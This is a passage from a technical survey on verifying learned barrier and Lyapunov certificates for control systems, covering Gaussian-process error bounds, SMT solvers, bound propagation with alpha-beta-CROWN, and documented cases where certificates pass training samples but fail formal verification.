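The norm assumption also fails in this example. Jagtap and colleagues argue that f has a bounded norm because it is continuous. But as Fiedler and colleagues point out, some continuous functions have infinite norm, even though functions of finite norm can approximate any continuous function. The jet-engine equations are polynomials, and every nonzero polynomial has infinite norm under the squared-exponential kernel. This is because a function with finite norm under this kernel has a unique extension beyond X that fades to zero far away, and a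 nonzero polynomial doesn't fade to zero.

The printed certificate also has errors. B has the wrong sign at the initial state (1, −1), where it is about 34, and at the unsafe state (−1, −2.5), where it is about −315. At (0, −0.323), B rises under every allowed input. The coefficients may be misprinted, but as printed they do not prove safety. The method is appealing because it makes a claim about all states from a few dozen measurements, but this example does not establish that claim.

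### Noise that moves the state

In these methods, each state has a single true successor, and noise affects only its measurement. If random disturbances move the state itself, the barrier condition must use the expected value of B after one step. Evaluating B at the predicted mean successor isn't enough. For B(x) = x², this omits the successor's variance.

A conditional mean embedding estimates the expected value directly. It uses the same kind of weights as the Gaussian-process mean, but applies them to the values of B at the recorded successors. Suppose the weights on three successors at some state x are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the rest are negligible. If B is 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 at these successors, the estimate is 0.56.

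The estimate's error is at most r‖B‖, where r bounds the kernel distance between the true and estimated distributions. If the estimate is 0.56, r = 0.02 and ‖B‖ = 3, the true expected value is at most 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62, so the tightened condition requires 0.62 ≤ B(x) + c.

Schön, Zhong and Soudjani combined this technique with barrier certificates in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates and Conditional Mean Embeddings* (2024). They define a set of possible transition distributions and turn the certificate conditions into an optimisation problem over the data, according to *Data-Driven Safety Verification using Barrier Certificates and Matrix Zonotopes* (2025). They published a follow-up, *Kernel-Based Learning of Safety Barriers*, in 2025. *LUCID* (2025), which is on the certification of stochastic systems, cites both papers.

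Because data from one state also help estimate the dynamics at neighbouring states, this kind of error bound doesn't require hundreds of noise draws at each state. It also holds for every B at once, which avoids the earlier problem of fitting B to the same draws used to estimate its average. However, r depends on how smoothly the distribution of successors changes with the state, so the method needs an assumption similar to the norm bound in place of repeated draws.

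### When sensors show only part of the state

All these methods assume the engineer can measure the whole state. Lefringhausen, Hanna and colleagues (2025), in *Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems with Latent States and Polynomial Dynamics*, drop this assumption and work from noisy sensor outputs. They assume the dynamics are polynomials of a known form with unknown coefficients. They also need a prior, which is a probability distribution over the coefficients that describes what the engineer believes before seeing the data.

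A sampling algorithm combines the prior with the data and draws many plausible sets of coefficients. A sum-of-squares program searches for one certificate that satisfies the conditions at every state for each system in a training sample. The engineer then tests the certificate on further systems from the same distribution. If it passes for all of them, the binomial test bounds the probability that it is invalid for the true system.

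In this test, each sample is an entire system. A failure probability of 5% therefore means that the certificate may fail for 5% of the systems plausible given the prior and the data. For the rest, it holds for every state in the certified set at all future times.

The test system is a two-dimensional model of a neuron with three unknown coefficients. A sensor records only the first coordinate, with noise, at 2,000 time steps. Lefringhausen and colleagues draw 696 systems for training and 232 for testing to obtain a failure probability of at most 5% with 99.9% confidence. The formula for testing a fixed certificate requires only 135 test systems for the same bound and confidence.

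They repeated the experiment 50 times with new data. The program found a candidate every time, 36 of the candidates passed the test, and all 36 were valid for the true system. When they drew the coefficients from the prior without using the data, the program found no candidate in any of the 50 runs, because the sampled systems differed too much for one certificate to cover them.

This result supports the method when its assumptions hold. All 50 runs used the same true system, which had the same polynomial form as the model and coefficients close to the centre of the prior. If the form or the prior is wrong, the sampled systems may all differ from the true one, and testing on more systems drawn from the same distribution won't reveal the mistake. The sampling algorithm also produces correlated draws, so Lefringhausen and colleagues discard 150 draws between each pair they keep. The remaining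 draws are still only approximately independent.

### What the model buys compared with scenario bounds

The Gaussian-process bound does not require independent samples, so the engineer can use consecutive states from one run, or choose each experiment after seeing the results of the last, as Berkenkamp and colleagues do. With scenario bounds, a log of a single run can lead to a false announcement in almost every repetition, as in the earlier example with f(x) = 0.5x + 0.2x³.

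With the slope kernel, the same log gives a more cautious result. A run from x = 1 never reaches a negative state. At x = −0.5, σ is 0.707, and if the norm is at most 1.1, the error bound is 0.78. The tightened condition fails at that point, so the engineer gets no certificate for that part of X and knows to collect more data there.

The conclusion also covers every state where the tightened condition holds, so the dynamics cannot steer runs into a small unchecked set, as happens in the halving system. If V decreases throughout a level set, the conclusion also holds over an unlimited horizon. Scenario bounds on fresh states or trajectories give a weaker conclusion, but they hold for any dynamics, including ones that jump. The Gaussian process guarantee requires the kernel and the bound on the norm to be right, and the confidence 1 − β does not account for the chance that either is wrong.

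### The objection that the norm is a guess

Fiedler and colleagues tested what happens when κ is wrong in safe Bayesian optimisation, which tunes a system such as a controller while trying only settings whose performance stays above a safety threshold. This problem differs from finding a certificate but relies on the same error bound. Published implementations had set κ to 2, 3 or 4 without deriving it.

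They first generated 100 functions of norm 10 and 10,000 noisy data sets for each. With κ = 2, the function left the error band somewhere for 27% of the data sets on average, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points across functions. The samples came from [0, 1], while the check covered [−2, 2]. Far from the samples, the band has a half-width of only 2, but a function of norm 10 can reach 10.

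They then ran the optimisation algorithm 10,000 times on one such function:

| How κ was chosen | Runs that tried an unsafe setting |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| Formula with the true norm | 0 |
| Formula with the norm set to 2.5 | 1,338 |

The formula was supposed to keep the failure rate below 1%. It did with the true norm, but more than 13% of runs were unsafe when the norm used was too small.

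In practice nobody knows the true norm. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways of expressing it, including integrals over frequencies and optimisation problems over finitely many points, and found no way to turn realistic engineering knowledge into a numerical upper bound in non-trivial cases. Choosing a very large value does not solve the problem, because it is unclear how large is large enough, and the error band may become so wide that the algorithm can't find any new safe setting.

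Data alone can only give a lower bound on the norm. In the slope-kernel example, the straight lines through the exact measurements have a norm of about 1.02, so a guess of 1 is too low. If we again replace each jump in the halving system with a steep ramp, so that the integral of the squared slope is finite, the true norm is about 78. The 70 states from the earlier grid check give an estimate of only about 0.4 because they all miss the ramps.

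The kernel raises a similar problem because engineers usually fit its length scale ℓ to the data, as Jagtap and colleagues do. A function with a finite norm for one length scale can have an infinite norm for another, so a poor fit can make the bounded-norm assumption false.

### Replies to the objection

One reply is to base safety on a Lipschitz constant instead of the norm. If f has Lipschitz constant L and the measurement error is at most E, then a measured successor y at state x₁ implies

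|f(x) − y| ≤ L|x − x₁| + E.

Fiedler and colleagues use this kind of bound to decide which settings are safe, and use the Gaussian process only to choose the next experiment among them. Errors in κ or the kernel can then slow the search but can't make it unsafe. Safety is certain if L and E are correct, but the algorithm is no longer proven to explore the whole safe region.

The same bound can replace κσ(x) in the tightened condition. In the slope-kernel example, f has a Lipschitz constant of 1.1 on X, and every state is within 0.025 of a sample, so predicting each successor from the nearest sample gives an error of at most 0.0275. The norm gives a looser bound of 0.123 because it limits only the total squared slope, which could all be concentrated between two samples.

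In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) recommend this approach to control engineers, who can often obtain L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. The guarantee still fails if L is too small, just as it does with a wrong norm, but an engineer can judge whether L is plausible by relating it to how fast a physical quantity changes.

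Other researchers keep the norm but estimate it from data. *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) estimates an upper bound and lets it vary between regions, which makes the error band less conservative where f is simple. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) adds statistical guarantees for the estimate and reports that its algorithm performed better and more safely than existing methods on a real inverted pendulum.

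These estimates improve on a fixed guess, but they still need an assumption about f, since no calculation on the 70 samples of the halving system could reveal the ramps between them. The experiments that supply the estimate must also be safe, but the engineer has to run them before having a reliable bound to show that they are. Fiedler and colleagues raise this practical difficulty about estimating Lipschitz constants, and it applies equally to norms.

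## Checking a learned certificate with SMT solvers and bound propagation

Once the engineer has a formula for the dynamics, from physics or from a learned model, checking a certificate takes no further data, only a test of whether an inequality between known functions holds at every state in a region. An SMT solver searches for a state where the inequality fails. Bound propagation computes upper and lower bounds on a function over a whole box of states. Both methods split the region into smaller boxes until they have settled each one, and the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the dimension of the state.

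### Searching for a violating state

The solver receives the negation of the certificate conditions. For a Lyapunov function in continuous time, Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, ask for a state x in the region with

|x| ≥ r and (V(x) ≤ 0 or V̇(x) ≥ 0),

where V̇ is the rate of change of V along the dynamics. If no state satisfies this formula, V meets both conditions everywhere in the region, except possibly within r of the equilibrium. The formula has to leave out a small ball because V̇ is zero at the equilibrium, which would otherwise count as a violation.

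Their solver, dReal, works with boxes and repeatedly cuts away parts that cannot contain a solution. Suppose, for example, that it searches [0.1, 1] for a state where V(x) = x² fails to decrease under the earlier system f(x) = 0.5x + 0.2x³. For positive x, this happens exactly when f(x) ≥ x.

1. On this box f is at most f(1) = 0.7. A violating state satisfies x ≤ f(x), so it cannot exceed 0.7, and the box shrinks to [0.1, 0.7].
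2. On the smaller box f is at most 0.419, so the box shrinks to [0.1, 0.419].
3. Two more rounds lower the upper end to 0.224 and then to 0.114.
4. On [0.1, 0.114], f is at most 0.057. A violating state would have to lie below 0.057 and above 0.1, so there is none.

On [0.1, 1.6] the first step removes nothing, because f(1.6) = 1.619. The solver then splits the box, say at 0.85. The lower half empties as before. In the upper half, a violating state must satisfy f(x) ≥ 0.85, and therefore x ≥ 1.127. It must then satisfy f(x) ≥ 1.127, which raises the lower end to about 1.32. Further rounds push the lower end towards 1.581, where the violations begin, and the solver returns a state from the remaining interval.

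In several dimensions, the solver can rarely settle a box by cutting alone, so it has to split much more often. Chang and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

### What the tolerance does to the answer

dReal gives one of two answers. Either the formula has no solution, or a slightly weakened version of it has one, in which each inequality may miss by a small tolerance δ. The first answer is a proof. The second may be a false alarm.

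With δ = 0.01 in the example, the solver may return x = 0.11 as a violation. V falls there from 0.0121 to 0.0031, but the drop of 0.009 is smaller than the tolerance. Any state within about 0.116 of the origin can be falsely reported as a violation in this way, so δ has to be small compared with the decrease of V at the edge of the excluded ball. A poor choice of δ can keep the solver from accepting a valid certificate, but it can't make it accept an invalid one.

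*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) computes lower and upper bounds on the smallest value of a quantity that should never be negative. Its algorithm reports success when the two bounds are within a tolerance δ of each other, even if the lower bound is still below zero. The result then shows only that the quantity never falls below −δ. An engineer can restore the proof by requiring the quantity to be at least δ when running the check.

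### Adding the counterexamples to the training data

A state that violates the conditions is also a useful training sample. Chang and colleagues built a loop on this idea:

1. They train a network V and a controller together until the conditions hold at the sampled states.
2. dReal searches the whole region for a violating state.
3. If it returns any, they add them to the samples and train again.
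4. If it proves that none exists, the loop ends and V is certified.

The paper extended such loops from polynomial certificates to neural networks. False alarms only lengthen training, because a state that nearly violates a condition is still a sensible training point. The networks use smooth activation functions because V̇ contains the derivative of V. The controller starts from a linear design for the linearised system, because training from random values rarely found a good controller.

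In their four robot problems, the solver used between 0.5% and 7% of the computing time, and training used the rest. The largest problem, a ducted fan, has six state variables. For the fan and a two-link arm, however, they relaxed the conditions slightly at the end to avoid numerical problems in dReal. The loop is not guaranteed to end, because the network may be too small to represent a valid certificate, or each round of training may repair one violation and create another.

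The software tools *Fossil* (2021) and *Fossil 2.0* (2024) automate this loop for Lyapunov functions, barrier certificates and related properties. Edwards, Peruffo and Abate's *A general framework for verification and control of dynamical models via certificate synthesis* (2025) covers tasks that combine reaching a goal, avoiding unsafe states and staying in a target set. According to Kong and colleagues, the false alarms still lengthen training in this framework, and extending it to noisy continuous-time systems remains an open problem.

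Solvers can also directly handle "if … then" conditions, which the earlier linear programs could not express. For example, Wooding and colleagues limit how fast their k-inductive barrier may rise only at states where its value is still below the unsafe level. This allows certificates that would be ruled out if the limit applied on all of X.

Many methods replace the solver in the loop with a faster search that follows the gradient of the violation from many starting points. Unlike dReal, this search can miss counterexamples, so finding none does not prove that the function is valid. *PolarNet* (2026) describes learner–falsifier methods as producing a valid Lyapunov function when the search finds no counterexample, which is true only if the search cannot miss one. The first stage of *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) stops when fewer than 1% of its searched states violate the condition and the set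 of counterexamples has stopped growing. The function is then a promising candidate, but some states are known to violate the condition.

### Passing an interval through two neurons

Bound propagation needs no search for a particular state. Suppose the unsafe set is [−1, 1] and a learned barrier is

B(x) = 0.6 + ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x),

where ReLU(y) = max(0, y) is the rectified linear unit. B must be positive on the unsafe set. It is, since B equals 0.6 for negative x and 0.6 + x for positive x.

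To prove this with intervals, we pass the whole range of x through the network. The first neuron receives values between −2 and 2 and outputs values between 0 and 2. The second outputs values between 0 and 1. B is therefore at least 0.6 + 0 − 1 = −0.4 and at most 0.6 + 2 − 0 = 2.6.

These bounds are correct but too wide to prove that B is positive. The lower bound combines a zero from the first neuron, which requires x ≤ 0, with a one from the second, which requires x = 1. No state produces both values, but the calculation includes this combination because it tracks each neuron's range separately.

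Splitting the interval repairs this:

| States | First neuron | Second neuron | Bounds on B | True range of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −0.4 to 2.6 | 0.6 to 1.6 |
| [−1, 0] | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| [0, 0.5] | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 1.6 | 0.6 to 1.1 |
| [0.5, 1] | 1 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.6 to 2.1 | 1.1 to 1.6 |

The lower bound is positive on each of the three pieces, so B is positive on the whole unsafe set. Splitting only at zero would not have been enough, because [0, 1] gives the same bounds as [−1, 1].

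### Keeping the connection with straight lines

A better method bounds each neuron by straight lines instead of constants. If the input y of a ReLU lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the output is at most u(y − l)/(u − l), the line through the points (l, 0) and (u, u) on the ReLU's graph. The output is at least αy for any slope α between 0 and 1.

In the example, the second neuron's output is at most (x + 1)/2, and the first neuron's is at least 2αx. Therefore

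B(x) ≥ 0.6 + 2αx − (x + 1)/2 = 0.1 + (2α − 0.5)x.

With α = 0, the right side falls to −0.4 at x = 1, which is no better than the interval bound. With α = 0.25, the terms in x cancel, and this proves that B is at least 0.1 on the whole interval without splitting it. The lines work better because they keep the bound a function of x until the last step, so the two neurons' contributions can offset each other.

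The verifier α,β-CROWN does this for large networks. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to apply it to control problems. The program writes the whole condition, including the controller, the dynamics and the certificate, as a sequence of elementary operations. It then works backwards from the output, replacing each operation with linear bounds, until it has a linear function of the state that lies below the condition everywhere in the box. The minimum of this function over the box is easy to compute. The α in the program's name refers to the slopes of the linear bounds, which it can adjust to tighten the final bound.

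If the minimum is not positive, the program splits the box and repeats the calculation on both halves, which is called branch and bound. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. In a typical run, the program first uses gradients to search for a counterexample, then does a single pass over the whole box, and splits it only if both are inconclusive. It returns "verified", "falsified" or, if time runs out, "unknown".

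The 2026 paper on Lipschitz networks bounds the condition over a box differently, from its value and slope at the centre. A Lipschitz constant K gives the bound

value at the centre − K × (half-width),

which is the covering argument from the grid method applied to a known function. If H limits how fast the slope changes, a tighter bound in one dimension is

value at the centre − |slope at the centre| × (half-width) − ½H × (half-width)².

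For the decrease x² − f(x)² of the small system on [0.2, 0.4], K is 0.74 and H is 2.1. The first formula gives a lower bound of −0.008, which doesn't prove that the decrease is positive. The second gives 0.013, which is enough to prove it, and the true minimum is 0.030. Both constants come from the known equations and network weights, so they avoid the guesswork of estimating Lipschitz constants from data.

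### Turning a level set into a box

A Lyapunov function usually proves stability on a sublevel set {V < ρ}, but α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes as input regions. Requiring V to decrease along trajectories throughout a surrounding box is often too strict. In the small system, V increases along trajectories near both ends of [−1.6, 1.6], so this check would fail even though V is valid closer to the origin.

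Li and colleagues instead check that every state x in the box meets at least one of two conditions. Either V decreases at x and the successor stays in the box, or V(x) ≥ ρ. With ρ = 2.4 in the small system, V decreases whenever |x| is below 1.549, and all other states in the box have V(x) ≥ 2.4. A run that starts in {V < 2.4} therefore stays in the box, and because V keeps falling, the run also stays in that level set.

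Near the equilibrium, this check has the same difficulty as the grid method, because V hardly decreases there. One of the programs that Li and colleagues print allows for this with a tolerance and checks

V(successor) < 0.9 V(x) + 0.000001.

If the run stays in the box, this proves that V falls to about 0.00001, because at that level the permitted rise equals the required 10% decrease. It does not prove convergence to the equilibrium. The remaining set may be small enough in practice, but its size in metres or degrees depends on how steep V is.

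### The largest systems verified so far

Continuous-time systems are harder for this method because V̇ is a sum of products, each a partial derivative of V times a velocity component, and linear functions bound products poorly. For two factors that both range from −1 to 1, the standard linear lower bound is −1 at the centre, where the product is 0. Halving both ranges reduces this error from 1 to 0.25, but in higher dimensions halving every range creates many more boxes.

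*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) extended α,β-CROWN with tighter bounds for derivatives and compared it with dReal:

| System | State variables | dReal | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 10.9 hours | 3.9 seconds |
| Pendulum with a weak motor | 2 | 28 minutes | 3.9 seconds |
| Path tracking | 2 | 114 seconds | 3.8 seconds |
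| Cart-pole | 4 | no answer | 21 hours |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | not reported | 58 hours |

The extended verifier was 30 to 10,000 times as fast on the two-dimensional systems. (The paper's stated range is 40 to 10,000, but the speedup calculated from its path-tracking figures is 30.) However, its running time rose from seconds in two dimensions to most of a day in four.

The quadrotor result also proves less than the others. The verifier checked the decrease in V only in a thin shell around the level set {V ≤ 0.2}, where V is between 0.2 and 0.20001. This shows that a run starting inside the set never leaves it, but not that the run approaches the equilibrium. The weaker result may be enough if only safety is needed, provided the level set contains no unsafe states.

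The same paper trained a controller for a quadrotor with twelve state variables but could not verify it. More than a million simulated runs all converged. If the runs were independent draws, then with 99% confidence, at most about five in a million starting states fail to converge. But longer gradient searches often found states where V did not decrease, so V is not a valid certificate for the region.

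Discrete-time conditions contain no derivative of V and are easier to bound. Li and colleagues mention a discrete-time check of the six-dimensional planar quadrotor but do not give its running time.

Two other papers report the same limit on dimension. *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) uses dReal for systems with noise and calls high-dimensional systems a significant challenge for both training and verification. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (August 2026) still describes high-dimensional certificates as challenging for dReal and α,β-CROWN. It relies on sampling for its high-dimensional example, including 262,144 points at distances between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻³ from the origin. All of them passed, which the paper correctly calls numerical evidence and not a certificate.

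### Exact checks for ReLU barriers

A barrier B represented by a ReLU network is piecewise linear. Within a region where each neuron stays either on or off, B(x) = w·x + b with constant w, so bounding the network there introduces no error. In continuous time, the verifier can check only the regions that the level set B = 0 passes through, because a trajectory has to cross that set to become unsafe.

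A network with four ReLUs, two for each absolute value, can represent B(x) = |x₁| + |x₂| − 1. The level set B = 0 is a diamond whose four sides each lie in a different linear region of the network. If the system is ẋ = −x, the gradient on the side where both coordinates are positive is (1, 1), and B changes at rate −x₁ − x₂ = −1. The rate is also −1 on the other three sides, so four short calculations prove that trajectories cross the sides only inwards. At a corner, where the gradient jumps, the rate must be negative for the gradients of both adjoining regions.

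For nonlinear dynamics, each region still requires solving a nonlinear problem, though a smaller one. The main difficulty is the huge number of possible on-off patterns. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) enumerates only the regions along the boundary. *SEEV* (2024) also changes the training so that the boundary passes through fewer regions, and uses fast approximate bounds to settle as many of them as possible before doing exact calculations. These methods suit barriers with few regions at the boundary, but they don't help with smooth networks.

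### Training on the bounds themselves

A valid certificate can be hard to verify. The two-neuron barrier B is positive throughout the unsafe set, but its interval lower bound over that set is −0.4. Increasing the barrier's constant from 0.6 to 1.1 raises the bound to 0.1, so the simplest method succeeds without splitting. Training can make such changes automatically because the bound is computed from the weights by ordinary arithmetic and so has a gradient.

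Kong and colleagues train on bounds of this kind, using the loss over cells described earlier. They start with a coarse division of X. At regular intervals they split the cells with the worst violations and merge neighbouring cells that pass by a wide margin, which concentrates the effort where the bounds are loose. They also prove a partial converse of their guarantee. If a network satisfies all conditions strictly, its loss falls to zero once the cells are small enough. A positive loss can therefore mean either that the network is invalid or that the cells are too large.

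The same loss can also train a controller. For a tilt-rotor aircraft model with three state variables and noise, Kong and colleagues trained both networks in about 23 hours and proved a probability of at least 95% of reaching forward flight safely. With a fixed controller, the largest system they verified has five dimensions and took about 32 hours.

Li and colleagues combine bounds with counterexamples. Their training set consists of boxes instead of points, and they split a box when training fails to make its lower bound positive. On the planar quadrotor, the resulting model was five times as fast to verify as one trained on counterexamples alone. An engineer who plans to use a verifier should consider training on its bounds from the start, although training then requires a formula for the dynamics, as verification does.

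### The model, the region and the arithmetic

A sound check proves a statement about the formula the engineer entered, so the proof does not cover any friction, delay or contact that the formula leaves out. The assumed equilibrium can also be wrong. According to the 2025 paper on two-stage training, Chang and colleagues mishandle the control input at the origin, so the origin is not an equilibrium of their controlled system and the convergence guarantee is unsound. dReal could not detect this because its formula excludes a ball around the origin. A successful check can still show that runs from a level set inside the region enter some neighbourhood of the origin, but not that they settle there.

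The size of the excluded ball also matters. Chang and colleagues call the states inside it physically insignificant. By their printed formula, the ball for the inverted pendulum has a radius of 0.2, which is an angle of about 11 degrees at zero speed. The two-stage paper excludes a level set {V ≤ c₁} instead of a ball. Its theorem also covers the excluded states, since runs that enter the level set never leave it.

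A run can leave the checked region even while V decreases. To rule this out, the run has to start in a level set that lies entirely within the region, or the engineer has to check separately that no run crosses the boundary. Li and colleagues do this boundary check in continuous time by verifying that the velocity never points outwards on the part of the boundary that the level set touches.

Rounding is a third source of error. The theorems assume exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds every result. An interval solver can keep the proof valid by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic doesn't do this, so a computed lower bound may be slightly too high. With 32-bit numbers near 1, a single operation can be off by about 0.00000006. The tolerance of 0.000001 in the example from Li and colleagues is only about 17 times as large, and a network involves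 thousands of operations. Many of these errors cancel, but a result that depends on the last few digits is still unproven. Requiring a margin well above the accumulated rounding error avoids the problem.

When the dynamics are unknown, the formula comes from data. Wooding and colleagues use the earlier dictionary method to reconstruct the system from a single run, then pass the result to an SMT solver. The proof also holds for the real system if the dictionary is complete and the measurements are noise-free, which they assume.

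In the halving system, an engineer who has never observed the jump would fit f(x) = 0.4 + (x − 0.4)/2. A solver can prove that this model moves no state up to 0.7 above 0.55, so the barrier B(x) = x − 0.7 is valid for the model. The real system still becomes unsafe at step 11. With a bound on the model error, the solver would instead check that 0.55 plus the error stays below 0.7. This allows an error of up to 0.15, but the model is off by 0.55 at the jump, so with a correct bound the solver would have rejected the certificate.

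To account for the error, the engineer can add its largest possible effect to the condition, as with the Gaussian-process bounds. This keeps the number of dimensions unchanged but assumes that the error acts in the worst direction at every state. Alternatively, the verifier can treat the error as an additional input that ranges over its own box, as Li and colleagues describe for disturbances. This is more precise, but the verifier must then split six dimensions for a system with three state variables and an unknown error in each. Either way, as the 2026 paper on Lipschitz networks stresses, the guarantee is exactly as certain as the error bound, so if the bound holds with 99% confidence, the conclusion about the real system does too.

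## Certificates that pass every sample and fail verification

A certificate can satisfy its conditions at every sample but violate them at states between samples. *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) warns that a network with zero training loss may violate a condition almost everywhere. A sound check that finds a violating state does not contradict a scenario bound, which allows the set of violating states to have probability up to ε.

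Few papers document these failures in full. They usually report training and verification times, but seldom report the number of samples, the verifier and the location of the violation together. According to *LyZNet* (2024), two earlier papers trained Lyapunov functions for one of its test systems without verifying them.

### Documented cases

Abate, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks*, describe the clearest case. The system is

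ẋ = −x + xy, ẏ = −y,

on a disc of radius 100 around the origin. Their network has two hidden units with quadratic activation, so V is a sum of two squares. Training produced a V that met the Lyapunov conditions at every random sample, but an SMT solver found a state where V does not decrease. They added this state to the samples and retrained. The second candidate met the conditions at all samples, old and new, and the solver found another violating state. The third candidate passed.

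The function V = x² + 2,000y², which has the same form, shows how small such a violation can be. Its rate of change is

V̇ = 2x²(y − 1) − 4,000y²,

which equals +2,050 at (95, 2). The violating set consists of two slivers at the edge of the disc, with |x| above 89 and y between about 1.4 and 3.6. They cover 0.094% of the disc, so 1,000 uniformly drawn states all miss them with a probability of 39%. Adding (95, 2) to the samples rules out this function but not x² + 2,300y², which still fails at (98, 2). Within this family, only a coefficient above about 2,500 works on the whole disc, so a training loop may need several counterexamples to get there.

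Wooding and colleagues give more details for their k-inductive barriers on the square [−2, 2]²:

| System | Initial samples | Solver | First violation found | Candidate that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 100 | Z3 | At (0, 1.875), near the edge of the square | Seventh |
| Pendulum | 1,000 | dReal | Near (0.481, −1), at the edge of the initial set | Eighth |
| System with exponential and trigonometric terms | 1,000 | dReal | In the initial set and at a corner of the unsafe set | Second |

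For the pendulum, a figure caption mentions only one retraining. These cases are weaker evidence, because the paper says that the training loss may stay above zero, so the candidates may already have failed at some samples. The initial samples also covered the initial sets thinly. If the 1,000 pendulum samples were uniform over the square, only about 31 fell in the initial set, which measures 1 by 0.5. There would then have been a 29% chance that no sample fell in a strip 0.02 wide along the edge where dReal found the violation. Sampling the initial sets more densely would have taken almost no extra computation, because the condition on initial states does not involve the dynamics.

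Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, report how the number of violations changes during training. Their verifier, also called Hyperlyve, divides the state space into the regions where a ReLU network is linear and returns one counterexample from each region that contains a violation. The table compares a candidate from an early training round with one from a late round, and gives the time two verifiers needed to find a first counterexample to the late one:

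| System | Violating regions, early | Violating regions, late | α,β-CROWN | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-link robot arm | 545 | 1 | 3,160 s | 13 s |
| Lorenz system | 221 | 1 | 47 s | 2.7 s |
| Inverted pendulum | 7 | 2 | 2.1 s | 1.9 s |
| The planar system above, small domain | 5 | 2 | 2.0 s | 2.0 s |
| The planar system above, large domain | 7 | 1 | 7.1 s | 2.6 s |

The last violations can evidently be much harder to find than the first. α,β-CROWN needed only 2.6 seconds to find one in the early robot-arm candidate. The paper does not state whether the rejected candidates had passed all their samples. Readers can't tell from the final loss either, because its smooth penalty stays positive even when every sample passes.

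Some failures are unrelated to the dynamics. In *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, two of four trained barriers failed verification, and both had boundaries that overlapped the unsafe set. One of the two had not finished training.

The twelve-dimensional quadrotor in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers* is a similar case, although no sound verifier was used. More than a million simulated runs converged, yet gradient searches found states where V did not decrease. Simulated runs test only the controller, so they can all converge even if the certificate is invalid. According to the paper, several earlier works relied on such simulations to validate their controllers.

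### Networks that already fail on the samples

In every case study, the pre-trained networks of Kong and colleagues violated a condition at one or more samples until the scenario program re-optimised the last layer. Unlike the earlier failures, these could be detected from the samples without a verifier.

The infeasible result does not show how close the networks were to being valid, because a single failure makes the program infeasible, however rare failures are. The number of failures would be more useful to an engineer. With 18 decision variables and 100,000 samples, the re-optimised certificates received a bound of ε = 0.00056. A fixed function that fails at 17 of 100,000 fresh samples gets the same bound from the binomial test, so a pre-trained network with fewer failures would have received a better one without re-optimisation.

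### Where violations gather

A solver typically returns one violating state, and which one depends on its search method, so reported locations are only a rough guide to where violations occur. There are still good reasons to check certain regions.

The decrease in V shrinks to zero near the equilibrium, so a tiny training error can turn it into an increase. Take the earlier system f(x) = 0.5x + 0.2x³ and suppose training produces V(x) = (x − 0.01)², whose minimum is slightly away from the equilibrium. From x = 0.005 the system moves to about 0.0025, and V rises from 0.000025 to 0.000056. V fails to decrease between 0 and about 0.0133, which is 0.7% of [−1, 1], and there is about a 50% chance that 100 uniform samples all miss this interval. Abate and colleagues prevent this particular error by using a network with no constant terms, which makes V(0) = 0, and a last hidden layer of squares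 with positive output weights, which keeps V from going negative.

Missed violations are likely to lie at the edge of the region, where samples have neighbours on only one side and nonlinear terms are often at their largest, as in the two slivers. When Wooding and colleagues tested their finished barriers against the stricter one-step condition, two of the three counterexamples lay within 0.01 of the edge of the square. The edge of a certified level set is also a likely place for violations. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) uses bisection to find the largest level set that passes verification, so the check fails just beyond it, either because of a real violation or because the verifier cannot decide.

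When V is a ReLU network, its slope jumps at kinks, so a sample on one side of a kink does not directly test the slope on the other. The final Lorenz certificate of Yarbrough and colleagues has 10,868 linear regions, so 10,000 samples would leave at least 868 of them without a sample. Positivity is easier to check than decrease. On a bounded region with flat sides, a linear V reaches its minimum at a corner, so if V is positive at every corner, it is positive throughout the region. With nonlinear dynamics, V̇ can reach its maximum anywhere in the region, so checking the corners is not enough.

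Switching adds conditions that ordinary samples may never test. *Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2026) gives each mode its own function and requires the new mode's function to be lower than the old one's at every switch. If the system switches only on a line or surface, a state drawn uniformly from X lands there with probability zero, so the engineer has to sample that line or surface separately.

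### Rejections that refute nothing

A certificate that fails to pass a verifier may still be valid. One cause is the solver's tolerance. Suppose V(x) = xᵀPx, the linear part of the dynamics lowers V at a rate of more than r|x|², and g is the nonlinear part. V decreases if

2xᵀPg(x) ≤ r|x|².

Both sides of the inequality are zero at the origin. *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Neural Lyapunov Functions* (2023) points out that the origin therefore counts as a violation once the solver weakens the formula by any positive δ. *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* (2023) adds that dReal's conservative interval arithmetic may return a counterexample near the origin for the same inequality.

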